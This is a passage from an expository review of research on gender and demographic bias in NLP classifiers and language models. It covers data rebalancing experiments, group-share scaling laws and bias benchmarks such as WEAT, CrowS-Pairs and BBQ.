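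Another correction, from *What's in a Name?* (2019), discourages the classifier from being more accurate for people with some kinds of first name than for others, so it doesn't need gender labels. Cheng and colleagues found that the bag-of-words version left a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.80 without correction.

Some of these correlations may be harmless. "Computer" is slightly more common in men's biographies, but it is also legitimately useful for recognising software engineers. When Cheng and colleagues measured femininity using only words unrelated to the occupation, the correlation under separate cutoffs fell to 0.60 for word embeddings. For BERT, a more advanced language model from 2018, it fell from 0.46 to about zero. The evidence that classifiers favour conformity itself, rather than words relevant to the occupation, is therefore much stronger for the simpler methods.

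### Rebalancing the training data

The correlation between an occupation's gender gap and its share of women does not show what causes the gap. When an occupation has few women, the classifier has few examples of how they describe themselves, which is a coverage problem. Female pronouns also count as evidence against the occupation, which is a skewed association. Experiments that change the training data can help distinguish between these explanations.

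Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, trained classifiers on BERT text representations and compared several ways of balancing the data. They summarised the 28 gaps by their root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared gap, which gives larger gaps more weight.

| Training data | Accuracy | RMS of the TPR gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.3% | 16.0 points |
| Women and men balanced overall | 82.3% | 15.6 points |
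| Women and men balanced within each occupation | 79.4% | 9.7 points |
| Every combination of gender and occupation balanced | 74.7% | 7.4 points |

Balancing the genders overall made almost no difference, but there was little overall imbalance to correct. Accuracy figures in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) imply that women make up about 45% of a reduced version of the dataset. The experiment therefore can't rule out that a group's overall share of mentions sometimes matters, but it does show that a dataset nearly balanced overall can have large imbalances within occupations, and that correcting these reduces the gaps.

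Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, balanced the genders within each occupation in two ways before fine-tuning RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. One method, discarding biographies of the more common gender, reduced the correlation between the gaps and the share of women from 0.76 to 0.32. Because this added no biographies of female surgeons, a shortage of examples cannot explain most of the original pattern, which suggests that the skewed association between gender and occupation does.

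Repeating biographies of the rarer gender also equalised the numbers, but the correlation fell only to 0.73, so equal counts alone are not enough. The network may have memorised the copies without learning anything that helped it with new biographies.

The improvement from discarding biographies was also easy to undo. When Orgad and colleagues retrained only the model's final layer on the original data, the correlation rose again to 0.70. The rest of the model still contained the information needed to recreate the pattern, so a company that adapts a "debiased" model to its own unbalanced data could bring the gap back.

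The make-up of the test set also affects the measured bias. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, trained RoBERTa on the original data and tested it on the original test set and two balanced versions. Both balanced versions had equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, one by repeating biographies and the other by discarding them. The correlation for TPR gaps hardly changed (0.78 on the original and 0.75 on both balanced versions), but the correlation for precision gaps went from 0.71 to −0.80 when biographies were repeated and −0.89 when they were discarded. Balancing changes each group's base rate, which affects precision but not the TPR. A researcher who measured only precision could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on the test set.

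### The same biographies and newer language models

Recent language models can guess occupations without any training on this dataset, so a gap in their answers reflects associations they learned elsewhere. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* reports that a version of Llama 3.1 was right about 76.4% of women and 69.2% of men. Although the model was more accurate for women overall, the gaps within occupations were large and went in both directions, with an RMS of 28.5 points. Small numbers of biographies in some occupations may have inflated this figure, so it is unsafe to conclude that Llama is more biased than BERT.

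In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) inserted 470 first names into the same scrubbed biographies to isolate the effect of gender. They used 270 biographies per occupation and tested four small open models. Because every name appeared in identical texts, differences in specialisation or writing style could not explain the results.

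The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recognised pastors more often when they had masculine names and dietitians more often when they had feminine ones. Given one biography of a pastor who wrote religious books for sports fans, it answered "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan, and "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Khadijah. Across all names, the correlation between a name's femininity and the TPR was −0.55 for pastors and 0.68 for dietitians. These correlations measure the consistency of the pattern, not the size of the gaps.

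The gap seems smaller in a commercial model. Hartmann and colleagues, who had tested their auditing method on Civil Comments, also applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with about 50,000 of the biographies. The AUC differed between women and men by about 0.02 to 0.045, though a difference in AUC is not directly comparable with a TPR gap. Estimating the AUC difference to within 0.02 took an average of 340 queries, and that margin is as large as the smallest difference they report.

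*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) includes the biographies in a comparison of 16 open models, but defines the gap as the difference between the mix of occupations predicted for women and the mix predicted for men. By this measure even a perfect classifier would have a gap, because the women and men in the dataset have different occupations.

Language models could also compound an imbalance if later models learn from the text they write. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a very small Qwen model on 27,752 of the human biographies, with equal numbers for each occupation but not for each gender. They then had it write new biographies, trained it further on those, and repeated the cycle five times. After each round, they tested it on real biographies by asking it to choose between two related occupations,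 such as nurse and physician.

When the model continued the openings of real biographies, its combined TPR gap rose from 13.2 to 20.4 after four rounds and was 19.4 after the fifth. The gap grew in favour of women for nurses and in favour of men for professors. When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in two rounds, then fell to 13.5. This fall was hardly an improvement, since the model's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 72% and its score on a general-knowledge test had fallen to the level of guessing.

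## Experiments that change a group's share of the training data

The biography experiments could not show what happens when a group is scarce in the training data, because nearly half of the biographies were about women. A more direct test is to train the same model several times, changing only how many examples come from the group, and measure how well each version works for that group.

### A scaling law for groups

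Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for the results of such experiments. If n_g of the n training examples come from group g, then

error for group g ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

The term with n_g covers what the model can learn only from the group's own examples, such as the meaning of a dialect word, while the term with n covers what it can learn from anyone's examples, such as ordinary grammar. The constant δ is the part that more data cannot reduce. The exponents p and q determine how quickly extra data help. If group membership is irrelevant to the task, σ is zero and the group's share makes no difference. τ is zero when a developer trains a separate model for each group, since other people's data then don't help.

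Suppose group B is 10% of a population and group A is the rest, a developer can afford 10,000 examples, and the error for each group is 3/√n_g + 2/√n + 0.05.

| Group B's share of the data | Error, group B | Error, group A | Average error in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37.0% | 10.0% | 12.7% |
| 10% | 16.5% | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| 19% | 13.9% | 10.3% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 11.2% | 11.2% | 11.2% |

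Raising group B's share from 1% to 10% more than halves its error. Raising it from 10% to 50% means adding four times as many examples as the group had at 10%, but lowers its error by only about five more percentage points. Group A's error barely rises as it loses examples, because it has so many.

The average error is lowest when group B supplies about 19% of the data, nearly twice its share of the population. With γ_g for a group's population share, and the same exponents for every group, Rolf and colleagues derive the best share as

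best share for group g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / sum of the same quantity over all groups

So if groups differ only in size, even a developer who cares only about average error should over-represent a small minority in the training data. A developer who wanted equal errors would raise the minority's share further, to 50% in this example.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and got very different results. In a set of pictures of animals and vehicles, the error for each group depended almost entirely on the number of examples from that group. By their estimates, the error on animals would fall from about 14% with 1,000 animal pictures to 7% with 4,000. Their only text dataset was a set of Goodreads book reviews, and the model had to predict each review's star rating. The groups were genres rather than groups of people, and the total number of reviews mattered more than the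 mix. Increasing the history reviews from 5,000 to 25,000 in a fixed total of 50,000 would lower the average error on history reviews by less than 0.002 stars, while doubling the total from 25,000 to 50,000 would lower it by about 0.03 stars.

The formula is better for describing the general shape of the curve than for deciding how much data to collect from each group. Rolf and colleagues drew ten small pilot samples of reviews and used each to calculate the best mix for a new set of 40,000. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on the sample. The formula also assumes that extra data never hurts, which was false for their skin lesion images. Leaving out one study, which had supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

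### Removing a group or corrupting its labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, argue that researchers have exaggerated the importance of a group's share. They removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group's examples from the training data and left the test data unchanged. In a separate experiment, they created label bias by changing some or all of the group's positive labels, such as "good credit risk", to negative ones. They did this for eight combinations of dataset and personal attribute, and trained each model ten times. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) gap, here the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's.

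| Data and attribute | Original data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), gender | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Local crime rates, race | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
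| Employment, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin photographs, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight pairs and significantly narrowed it in one. The Adult data, from the 1994 US census, fit the idea of diminishing returns. Removing all the women raised the gap between men and women to 0.21, but removing 80% of them barely changed it, apparently because the remaining 20% were enough to prevent most of the increase.

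Flipping labels did far more damage, although the last column exaggerates the contrast. A model trained on Adult with every positive label for women flipped learns that no woman earns more than $50,000, whereas a model trained without women learns nothing about them. Flipping 20% of the labels, a more realistic error, significantly widened the gap in four of the eight pairs, by 7 to 13 percentage points.

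The damage from wrong labels also depended on how well other features served as proxies for the group, since the models did not receive the group attribute. Ceccon and colleagues measured this by training a second model to guess the group from those features. Its AUC was above 0.9 for Adult, the crime data and the X-rays, where flipped labels caused the largest gaps, but below 0.7 for COMPAS and the employment data. In COMPAS, the flipped labels lowered the TPR of both groups, so the gap between them hardly grew.

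The results give good reason to check labels before adding data, but little support for the claim that a group may be better off left out if some of its labels are wrong. With 20% of the positive labels flipped, the gap was smaller without the group than with it in six of the eight pairs, but five of these six differences were smaller than their standard deviations. The sixth was for marital status, where removing the group narrowed the gap even when the labels were correct.

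Five of these datasets are tables, two are collections of medical images, and none consists of text. A table column such as age or hours worked means the same thing for everyone, but a word can mean different things to different groups, as the teenager's "sick" and the AAE speaker's "ass" show. A language model may therefore have more to learn from a group's own examples than a model that predicts income does. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest using scarce, carefully labelled data from a small group for testing instead of training. This makes sense because a small test sample can hide a large gap between groups, as long as the test labels don't repeat the bias of the training labels.

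### Why share matters for some groups and not others

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, ran a similar test on four datasets, including Civil Comments, a collection of online news comments. They trained a model on a random sample, then fine-tuned it on 11 datasets of equal size in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. For each attribute, they fitted a straight line to the results. Its slope is the change in balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) as the group's share goes from 0% to 100%.

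The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The share of men or of older patients made almost no difference for chest X-rays, but the hospital or archive that supplied the image mattered a great deal for skin lesions. The groups in Civil Comments were comments that mentioned an identity, so the experiment varied the share of comments about a group, not the share written by its members. The table gives the results from fine-tuning the whole model.

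| Comments that mention | Share of all comments | Toxic share among them | Toxic share among the rest | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 3% | 26% | 11% | 0.094 |
| Race | 9% | 26% | 10% | 0.037 |
| Religion | 16% | 13% | 11% | 0.031 |
| Gender | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.023 |
| (Random half of the comments) | 50% | 11% | 11% | 0.008 |

A slope of 0.094 means that performance differs by about nine percentage points between a model trained only on one kind of comment and a model trained on none of that kind. Few developers could change a share that much. If the relationship were linear, raising comments about sexual orientation from 3% to 10% of the data would add only 0.7 points. The true benefit may be about twice that, because performance generally changed faster when the share was near 0% or 100%. When the researchers retrained only the model's final layer, no slope in Civil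 Comments exceeded 0.004.

Alloula and colleagues propose the latent separation hypothesis to explain the variation. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, its representation, before making a decision. The hypothesis is that a group's share matters if the model represents that group's examples differently from other examples with the same label. For example, a network that sorts digits into odd and even has to distinguish a 3 from an 8 but can ignore their colour. In their experiment, fine-tuning without red digits hardly affected accuracy on red digits, while fine-tuning without the digits below 5 sharply lowered accuracy on those.

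They measure separation by the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between two groups in the probability that a representation falls in any given region, with 0 for identical groups and 1 for groups that never overlap. If this distance is at most ε for each label, they prove that

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

In the proof, a classifier with a fixed representation marks out a region and labels everything inside it toxic. If the toxic comments about two groups have nearly the same distribution, nearly equal proportions of them fall inside any region, and the same is true of harmless comments. Neither group's accuracy can then differ much from the overall accuracy, whatever mix of data determined the boundary. If ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy changes by one point, a group's accuracy can change by at most seven points.

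The theorem assumes a choice between two labels, an unchanging test population, and fine-tuning that does not change the representation. It guarantees that share matters little when groups overlap, but the evidence that share matters when they are far apart comes only from experiments. Across groups, separation correlated with sensitivity to share even when the researchers fine-tuned whole models or trained them from scratch, although the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. When they trained a chest X-ray model to represent groups more similarly, the average slope fell from 0.010 to zero, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the model may have lost useful medical information.

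One reason for caution about the hypothesis is that Alloula and colleagues' estimate of the distance between groups can be lower than the distance in the theorem. They estimated the distance separately for each number in the representation and took the average, but two groups can look alike on every number and still differ in how the numbers combine.

Alloula and colleagues rejected label imbalance as a general explanation because it failed to predict the results for medical images. In Civil Comments, however, it did predict them, with a correlation of −0.95 between imbalance and the change in the model's loss. Increasing the share of comments about sexual orientation also increased the share of toxic comments in the fine-tuning data. A tendency to call more comments toxic cannot fully explain the results, because the AUC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, had a slope of 0.089. But the experiment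 does not separate the effect of mentioning sexual orientation more often from the effect of a skewed association between those mentions and toxicity.

### When simple balancing works

Other researchers have had good results from balancing. A developer can subsample, discarding examples from larger groups until all groups are the same size, or reweight, making examples from smaller groups count for more in training. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tried both on four datasets, including Civil Comments, in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). They divided the comments into four groups according to whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned an identity. With ordinary training, accuracy in the worst-served group was 61.3%. Reweighting the groups raised it to 72.0% and subsampling them to 71.8%, slightly higher than the 69.9% from a more complicated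 method that gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest error.

This result does not contradict Ceccon and colleagues, because the balancing removed the association between identity and toxicity while only slightly increasing the share of comments that mentioned an identity. That share rose from 40% of the training data to 50%. The toxic share rose from 16% to 50% among these comments and from 8% to 50% among the others. Part of the gain did not require information about identities, since reweighting only the toxic and harmless comments gave 67.5%.

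Subsampling the four groups keeps only about 51,000 of 269,000 comments, so the improvement cannot have come from additional examples. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for one type of linear classifier, discarding data to balance the groups can help the worst-served group when the data have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common).

Tweets provide a similar test of author share, with dialect as a rough proxy for the author's group. Han and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on tweets, half in African American English and half in standard English. Despite the equal shares, the true positive rate (TPR) gap between the dialects was 31.0 points, partly because the mix of positive and negative tweets differed between them. Balancing the dialects within each sentiment raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0% but still left a gap of 21.5 points.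 Giving the model each author's dialect as an additional input reduced the gap to 13.8 points, which suggests that the model needed to treat the two dialects differently.

Balancing also has limits. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that it barely helped in a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, where the misleading clue, a word such as "never", appeared in only a small part of the data. The benefit of reweighting also tended to fade during long training, while subsampling was more stable. In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, reweighting helped most when a group's share was close to zero, had little effect on two of the datasets, and made the Goodreads predictions worse. Reweighting can give a group's few examples more influence on a model, but it cannot add the words and situations missing from those examples.

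The conflicting results are easier to reconcile by considering what a larger share would add. It should help when the group has very few examples, the task depends on something only those examples can teach, and the labels are correct. When a group already has thousands of examples and its features mean the same as everyone else's, adding more will probably change little. Correcting a skewed association requires examples with particular labels, such as the harmless passages containing identity words that Dixon and colleagues added. "Underrepresentation is overstated" is a fair conclusion about many tables of personal data, but it remains unproven for text because the best text experiments changed the labels along with the shares.

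### Shares in the training of language models

In language models, a group's share of the training data has the clearest effects when the groups are different languages, because languages differ far more than groups of people who write the same language. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) trained over 100 models on 23 languages. As each language family's share of the data rose, the error in predicting its text fell along a power law, much as in Rolf and colleagues' formula. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) refines this by making each language's error depend on the shares of all the others, since a model can apply some of what it learns from one language to another.

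A model can get better at predicting a language without treating its speakers better. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) gave models further pretraining in Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Turkish, then tested how accurately they simulated the values of people in countries where those languages are spoken. Average accuracy rose for all six language groups, but by only about 1.6%, and it fell on some questions.

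Fine-tuning on material about one country has been even less reliable. *Population Fidelity* (2026) measured how well models' answers matched those of demographic groups in surveys. Fine-tuning for German culture improved the match in 42.5% of 1,440 comparisons and worsened it in 49.7%. Within Germany, it improved the match in only 18 of 48 comparisons. The results for Mexico were nearly the same.

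Adding data for one group can also increase a model's error for another. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on the five demographic profiles that each had simulated worst. For the model Bielik, all five were American. After fine-tuning, its five worst profiles were all of elderly Chinese people, and the error for one of them had risen by 251%. The average change across the 58 profiles outside the fine-tuning data was not significant, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed this increase.

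Who rates text matters, as well as who writes it. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on women's feedback had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models fine-tuned on men's, consistently across seven model architectures. But leaving a group out of the ratings does not always make its views harder to predict. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) trained a Llama model to predict how people from different backgrounds would rate offensive text, leaving out groups such as Brazilians and people aged 50 or over. On some measures, the model predicted individual and group ratings better for the omitted groups than for those in its training data, but it did worse for them at the level of the whole population. The omitted groups may have been easier to predict anyway, so this does not prove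 that their data were unnecessary.

None of these studies repeats Alloula and colleagues' experiment with a large language model, varying one group's share of the pretraining text in small steps. The evidence is especially limited for dialects. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared how language models handle the same content in different dialects and found persistent disparities. It trained no models, so it could not determine whether the disparities arose in pretraining or post-training, and it calls for controlled experiments to find out.

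## Gender and occupations in language models: word counts, benchmarks and their validity

Gender is easy to count in English text because common pronouns such as "he" and "she" mark it. Researchers can therefore trace it from word counts in a corpus, through experiments that alter the corpus, to scores on standard tests, called benchmarks.

Published counts show more references to men than to women. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) cites figures for Wikipedia and for the training data of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) counts male and female terms in the BabyLM corpus and in a reconstruction of the Wikipedia and book text used to train BERT. The BabyLM corpus contains 100 million words of speech to children, children's books, subtitles and other text, and researchers use it to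 train small experimental models.

| Corpus | Unit counted | Male references per female reference |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM's training data | "he/him" and "she/her" | 5.5 |
| Wikipedia | Sentences that refer to a gender | about 2.3 (70% male) |
| BabyLM corpus | Gender terms | 2.0 (2.07% and 1.03% of the text) |
| BERT corpus, rebuilt | Gender terms | 1.4 (1.83% and 1.30%) |

Because the units differ, PaLM's text was not necessarily more male than Wikipedia. Only the last two rows are directly comparable.

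These mention shares don't measure which occupations or traits appear with which gender. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied such associations in more than 65 million words from books, films, television, and the conversations of children and adults. They found gender stereotypes consistently across these sources, so the skew is not limited to the web.

### Association tests

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is the standard way to look for stereotypes in word embeddings. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts (*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, 2016). WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, which is higher for words that occur in similar contexts.

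*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) gives an example that compares maths words, such as "algebra", with arts words, such as "poetry". Each of these words, w, receives a score:

s(w) = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

The male words include "he" and "brother", and the female words "she" and "sister". The test then compares the two sets:

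effect size = (average s of maths words − average s of arts words) / standard deviation of s over both sets

Suppose "math" scores 0.06, "algebra" 0.02, "literature" 0.00 and "poetry" −0.04. The first two words average 0.04 and the last two −0.02. The standard deviation is about 0.042, so the effect size is 1.4 out of a maximum of 2. If every score were a tenth as large, the effect size would still be 1.4. The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, so a tiny but consistent difference can produce a very high value.

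To check significance, the test divides the same words into two new sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference exceeds the original. Four maths words and four arts words allow only 70 divisions.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that embeddings trained on web text associated flowers with pleasantness more than insects (effect size 1.50), and European American names more than African American names (1.41). They had to drop some African American names that were too rare in the corpus, so the test could not cover the names for which representation imbalance was most severe.

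The embeddings also contained accurate information about the proportion of women in various occupations, so a high score for an occupation may reflect the labour market as well as prejudice in the text.

Both high and low WEAT scores can be misleading. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that the test can confirm a stereotype but cannot prove that none exists, since another choice of words might reveal one.

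In newer models, a word's representation depends on the sentence around it, so researchers have to choose a context for the words they test. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) gives BERT each word by itself and averages the effect size over the model's layers. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts the words in template sentences instead. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) ran 92 association tests on contextual models, 34 of them about gender.

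### Sentence pairs: WinoBias, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet

Other benchmarks test models on whole sentences. WinoBias tests coreference resolution, which here means working out whom a pronoun refers to. One item is "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy", and a paired item replaces "he" with "she". The pronoun refers to the physician in both, but the first version is classed as stereotypical based on US labour statistics. The bias score is the difference in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. In one experiment by Orgad and colleagues, a model based on RoBERTa scored 6.6 points higher on the stereotypical sentences.

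CrowS-Pairs consists of paired sentences written by crowd workers, one more stereotypical than the other. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the format with "The software developer was a man" and "The software developer was a woman". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, ideally 50%. StereoSet is similar but adds an unrelated option to test the model's basic language ability.

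A model that chose at random would also score 50%. Trhlik and colleagues averaged scores from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet and compared them with scores for grammar and general knowledge. The correlation was 0.83 across nine BabyLMs and 0.75 across 16 standard models, so more capable models tended to have worse bias scores. A weak model's good score may therefore mean only that it has not learned enough to recognise the stereotype.

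### How BBQ scores an ambiguous question

Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) by hand. It contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions. In one item, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is "Who is bad at math?" The possible answers are the girl, the boy and "unknown". "Unknown" is correct because the text gives no evidence about either child. A longer version adds that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing, which makes "the girl" correct. Other versions reverse the roles.

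BBQ also includes the question "Who is good at math?" A model might name the girl in answer to any question, perhaps because of how often words like "girl" occurred in its training data. A model that follows the stereotype would name the girl for one question and the boy for the other, so asking both questions distinguishes the two cases.

For ambiguous questions, the bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers that name a person) − 1]

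A little algebra reduces this to the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of counter-stereotyped ones, divided by the number of questions. Three invented models answer 1,000 ambiguous questions:

| Model | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 980 | 20 | 0 | 98% | 2% |
| Guessing | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0% | 0% |
| Stereotyping | 600 | 300 | 100 | 60% | 20% |

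The guessing model has a perfect bias score although it never gives the right answer. The cautious model's score is almost as good, although all its mistakes follow the stereotype. A published bias score therefore means little without the accuracy, and neither figure shows how the model behaves when the text does contain the answer. For those questions, BBQ calculates the bias score without the factor (1 − accuracy). It is also useful to compare accuracy when the right answer fits the stereotype with accuracy when it does not.

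Parrish and colleagues tested models that are long out of date. None answered more than 67.5% of the ambiguous questions correctly. The share of errors that followed a stereotype ranged from 56% for a small version of RoBERTa to 77% for UnifiedQA, the most capable model. When the text contained the answer, accuracy was up to 3.4 percentage points higher overall if that answer fitted the stereotype. On questions about gender, the gap exceeded five points for most models.

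BBQ remains in use, and *MASCRDM* (2026) applies the same scoring to current work on reducing bias. But Parrish and colleagues warn against treating a low score as proof that a model is unbiased. Most categories have only 25 templates, all based on stereotypes from the English-speaking United States. Wording can also affect the score, since some of the larger models relied on gender stereotypes more often when a question used names such as "Robert" than when it used "man" or "woman".

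### Changing the training text

To test whether the corpus causes such scores, researchers have rewritten the text before training. Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped, so a corpus containing "she is a nurse" also gets "he is a nurse". An invented corpus of 150 sentences shows how this differs from adding more text about women.

| Training text | "Engineer" with he / she | "Nurse" with he / she | Total he / she |
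|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 / 20 | 10 / 40 | 90 / 60 |
| Half of the "she" sentences repeated | 80 / 30 | 10 / 60 | 90 / 90 |
| Swapped copy of every sentence added | 100 / 100 | 50 / 50 | 150 / 150 |

Repeating sentences and swapping both balance the mention shares, but repeating makes "nurse" more female (86%, up from 80%), while swapping removes the association between gender and occupation.

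Trhlik and colleagues tried this on the BabyLM corpus, enlarging it by about 59%. They trained a small BERT-like model from scratch, which took about 30 hours of processor time instead of the 500 or more that BERT needs. Bias grew less during training than with the original text. In a control run, they repeated the same number of randomly chosen sentences without swapping anything. This harmed the model's language performance just as much but reduced bias only slightly.

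The control rules out repetition as the main explanation. It does not separate the effect of a low mention share from that of a skewed association, because swapping corrects both. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that gender imbalance is a major cause of bias, but a control like the middle row of the table would better test whether the imbalance in numbers matters by itself.

They also tested whether toxic text contributes to bias. Deleting the toxic and hateful sentences, about 3.4% of the corpus, lowered the bias score significantly, while deleting as many harmless sentences did not have the same effect. But when they had Llama 3.3 rewrite the toxic sentences in harmless language, the score barely fell. They suggest that Llama may have introduced its own biases. Another possibility is that the deletions removed mentions of particular groups along with the abuse. Detoxify, one of the two programs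 they used to find toxic text, may itself be biased against minorities.

The small models are useful only if they respond to debiasing as larger ones do. Across a handful of debiasing methods, changes in the small model's bias and performance correlated at 0.98 with those in BERT. This figure probably overstates the match, because the statistical method finds the combination of the two measures that correlates best. BERT is also very small by current standards, and Trhlik and colleagues recommend confirming promising results on larger models.

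### Pretraining on rewritten text

Swapping words from a list often produces bad grammar, such as "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek". Qian and colleagues therefore paid crowd workers to rewrite 98,583 passages so that they referred to a different gender, race or age group, and trained a model to do the same. They used it to rewrite RoBERTa's training text, replacing passages instead of adding copies, and trained a model called FairBERTa on the result. Some of the new text was false (Queen Victoria could become King Victor, for example), but average accuracy on ordinary language tasks hardly changed.

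The table compares FairBERTa with RoBERTa. The ideal CrowS-Pairs score is 50%, and on the other tests lower is better. HolisticBias measures how often a model treats two descriptions of people, such as two words for age, significantly differently when each is placed in the same sentences.

| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB of text | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
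| WEAT and SEAT, significant results | 53.5% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 36.7% |
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1% | 19.9% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3% | 51.9% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9% | 38.9% | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 63.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0% | 55.0% | 53.9% | 57.6% |

FairBERTa scores better on gender in both HolisticBias and CrowS-Pairs, but the two benchmarks give conflicting results for age. With 16 GB of text, rewriting improved the HolisticBias score for age and made the CrowS-Pairs score much worse. With 160 GB, the opposite happened.

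Qian and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to faulty items in CrowS-Pairs. Blodgett and others had already criticised the benchmark in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), an inventory of pitfalls in fairness benchmarks. A pair is a valid test only if it contains a real stereotype and its two sentences differ in nothing that affects their probability except the group they mention. The crowd workers who wrote the pairs did not always meet these conditions. For BBQ, by contrast, Parrish and colleagues had five people answer sample questions from each template, and rewrote the template if fewer than four chose the intended answer.

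Chance probably also explains some of the disagreement. The CrowS-Pairs percentages for gender are consistent with a set of 262 pairs, so the fall from 52.3% to 51.9% is a change of one pair. The margin of error for that many pairs is about six percentage points, and none of the four gender scores clearly differs from 50%. The evidence that rewriting reduced gender bias therefore comes mainly from HolisticBias.

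### Pretrained model or fine-tuning data?

Qian and colleagues also applied the rewriting to fine-tuning data and measured how often a classifier's answer changed when the demographic words in its input changed. With 160 GB of pretraining text, the rate was 4.7% for ordinary training, 3.6% when only the pretraining text was rewritten, and 3.2% when the fine-tuning text was rewritten, whether or not the pretraining text was too. With 16 GB, rewriting both lowered the rate more than rewriting either alone. The same program rewrote the training text and the test text, which may have given the models trained on rewritten text an advantage.

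In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether bias passes from a pretrained model to the classifier built from it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks: predicting occupations from biographies, introduced by De-Arteaga and colleagues, and detecting toxic Wikipedia comments, introduced by Dixon and colleagues.

Before fine-tuning a language model for a task involving occupations, researchers measured how much more probability the model assigned to "she is a surgeon" than to "he is a surgeon", correcting for each pronoun's overall probability. They then tried to change this bias by adding random noise to the model, subtracting the gender-related part of its embeddings, and skipping pretraining.

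Debiasing the pretrained model had little effect on the finished occupation classifier, which was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one, however strong the debiasing. Even a model with no pretraining developed nearly the same pattern of gender gaps across occupations.

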